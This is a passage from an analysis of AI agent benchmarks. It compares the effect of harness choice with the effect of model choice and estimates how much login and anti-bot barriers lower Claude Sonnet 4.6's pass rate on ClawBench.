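That ratio depends heavily on which models were tested. The weakest model was GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model that few companies would choose for demanding office work. Among the three leading models, the gap was only 0.106, or 1.2 times the harness gap. The estimate also leaves out differences in how much a harness affects each model. In EvoCowork, GLM's score varied by 20 points across four harnesses and Sonnet's by about 6, while the two models were 8 points apart in Claude Code. A company choosing between good models could therefore lose more points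 by using a bad harness than by using the weaker model.

Incomplete tools or a badly matched harness can cause most of the failures in a particular setup, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that access and delivery are the main bottlenecks in general. Once agents have suitable tools and deliver their files reliably, most of the remaining failures come from incomplete plans, overlooked information and wrong results.

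There is no experiment of this kind for login, only the ClawBench sample of runs on live websites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 33.3% of tasks, and anti-bot pages or login problems played a part in 38% to 50% of its sampled failures. If the sample is representative, those problems affected 26% to 33% of all its attempts. The calculation used for missing files then suggests that the model would have passed about 45% to 50% of tasks without access problems, a gain of 12 to 17 percentage points.

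That is a substantial gain, but the estimate is based on labels for only 26 runs. It also assumes that the blocked tasks were no harder than the rest, and the GLM figures show that this assumption can be badly wrong. An office agent with an existing account and an approved connection would probably gain less. An agent that needed a phone verification code might be unable to start.
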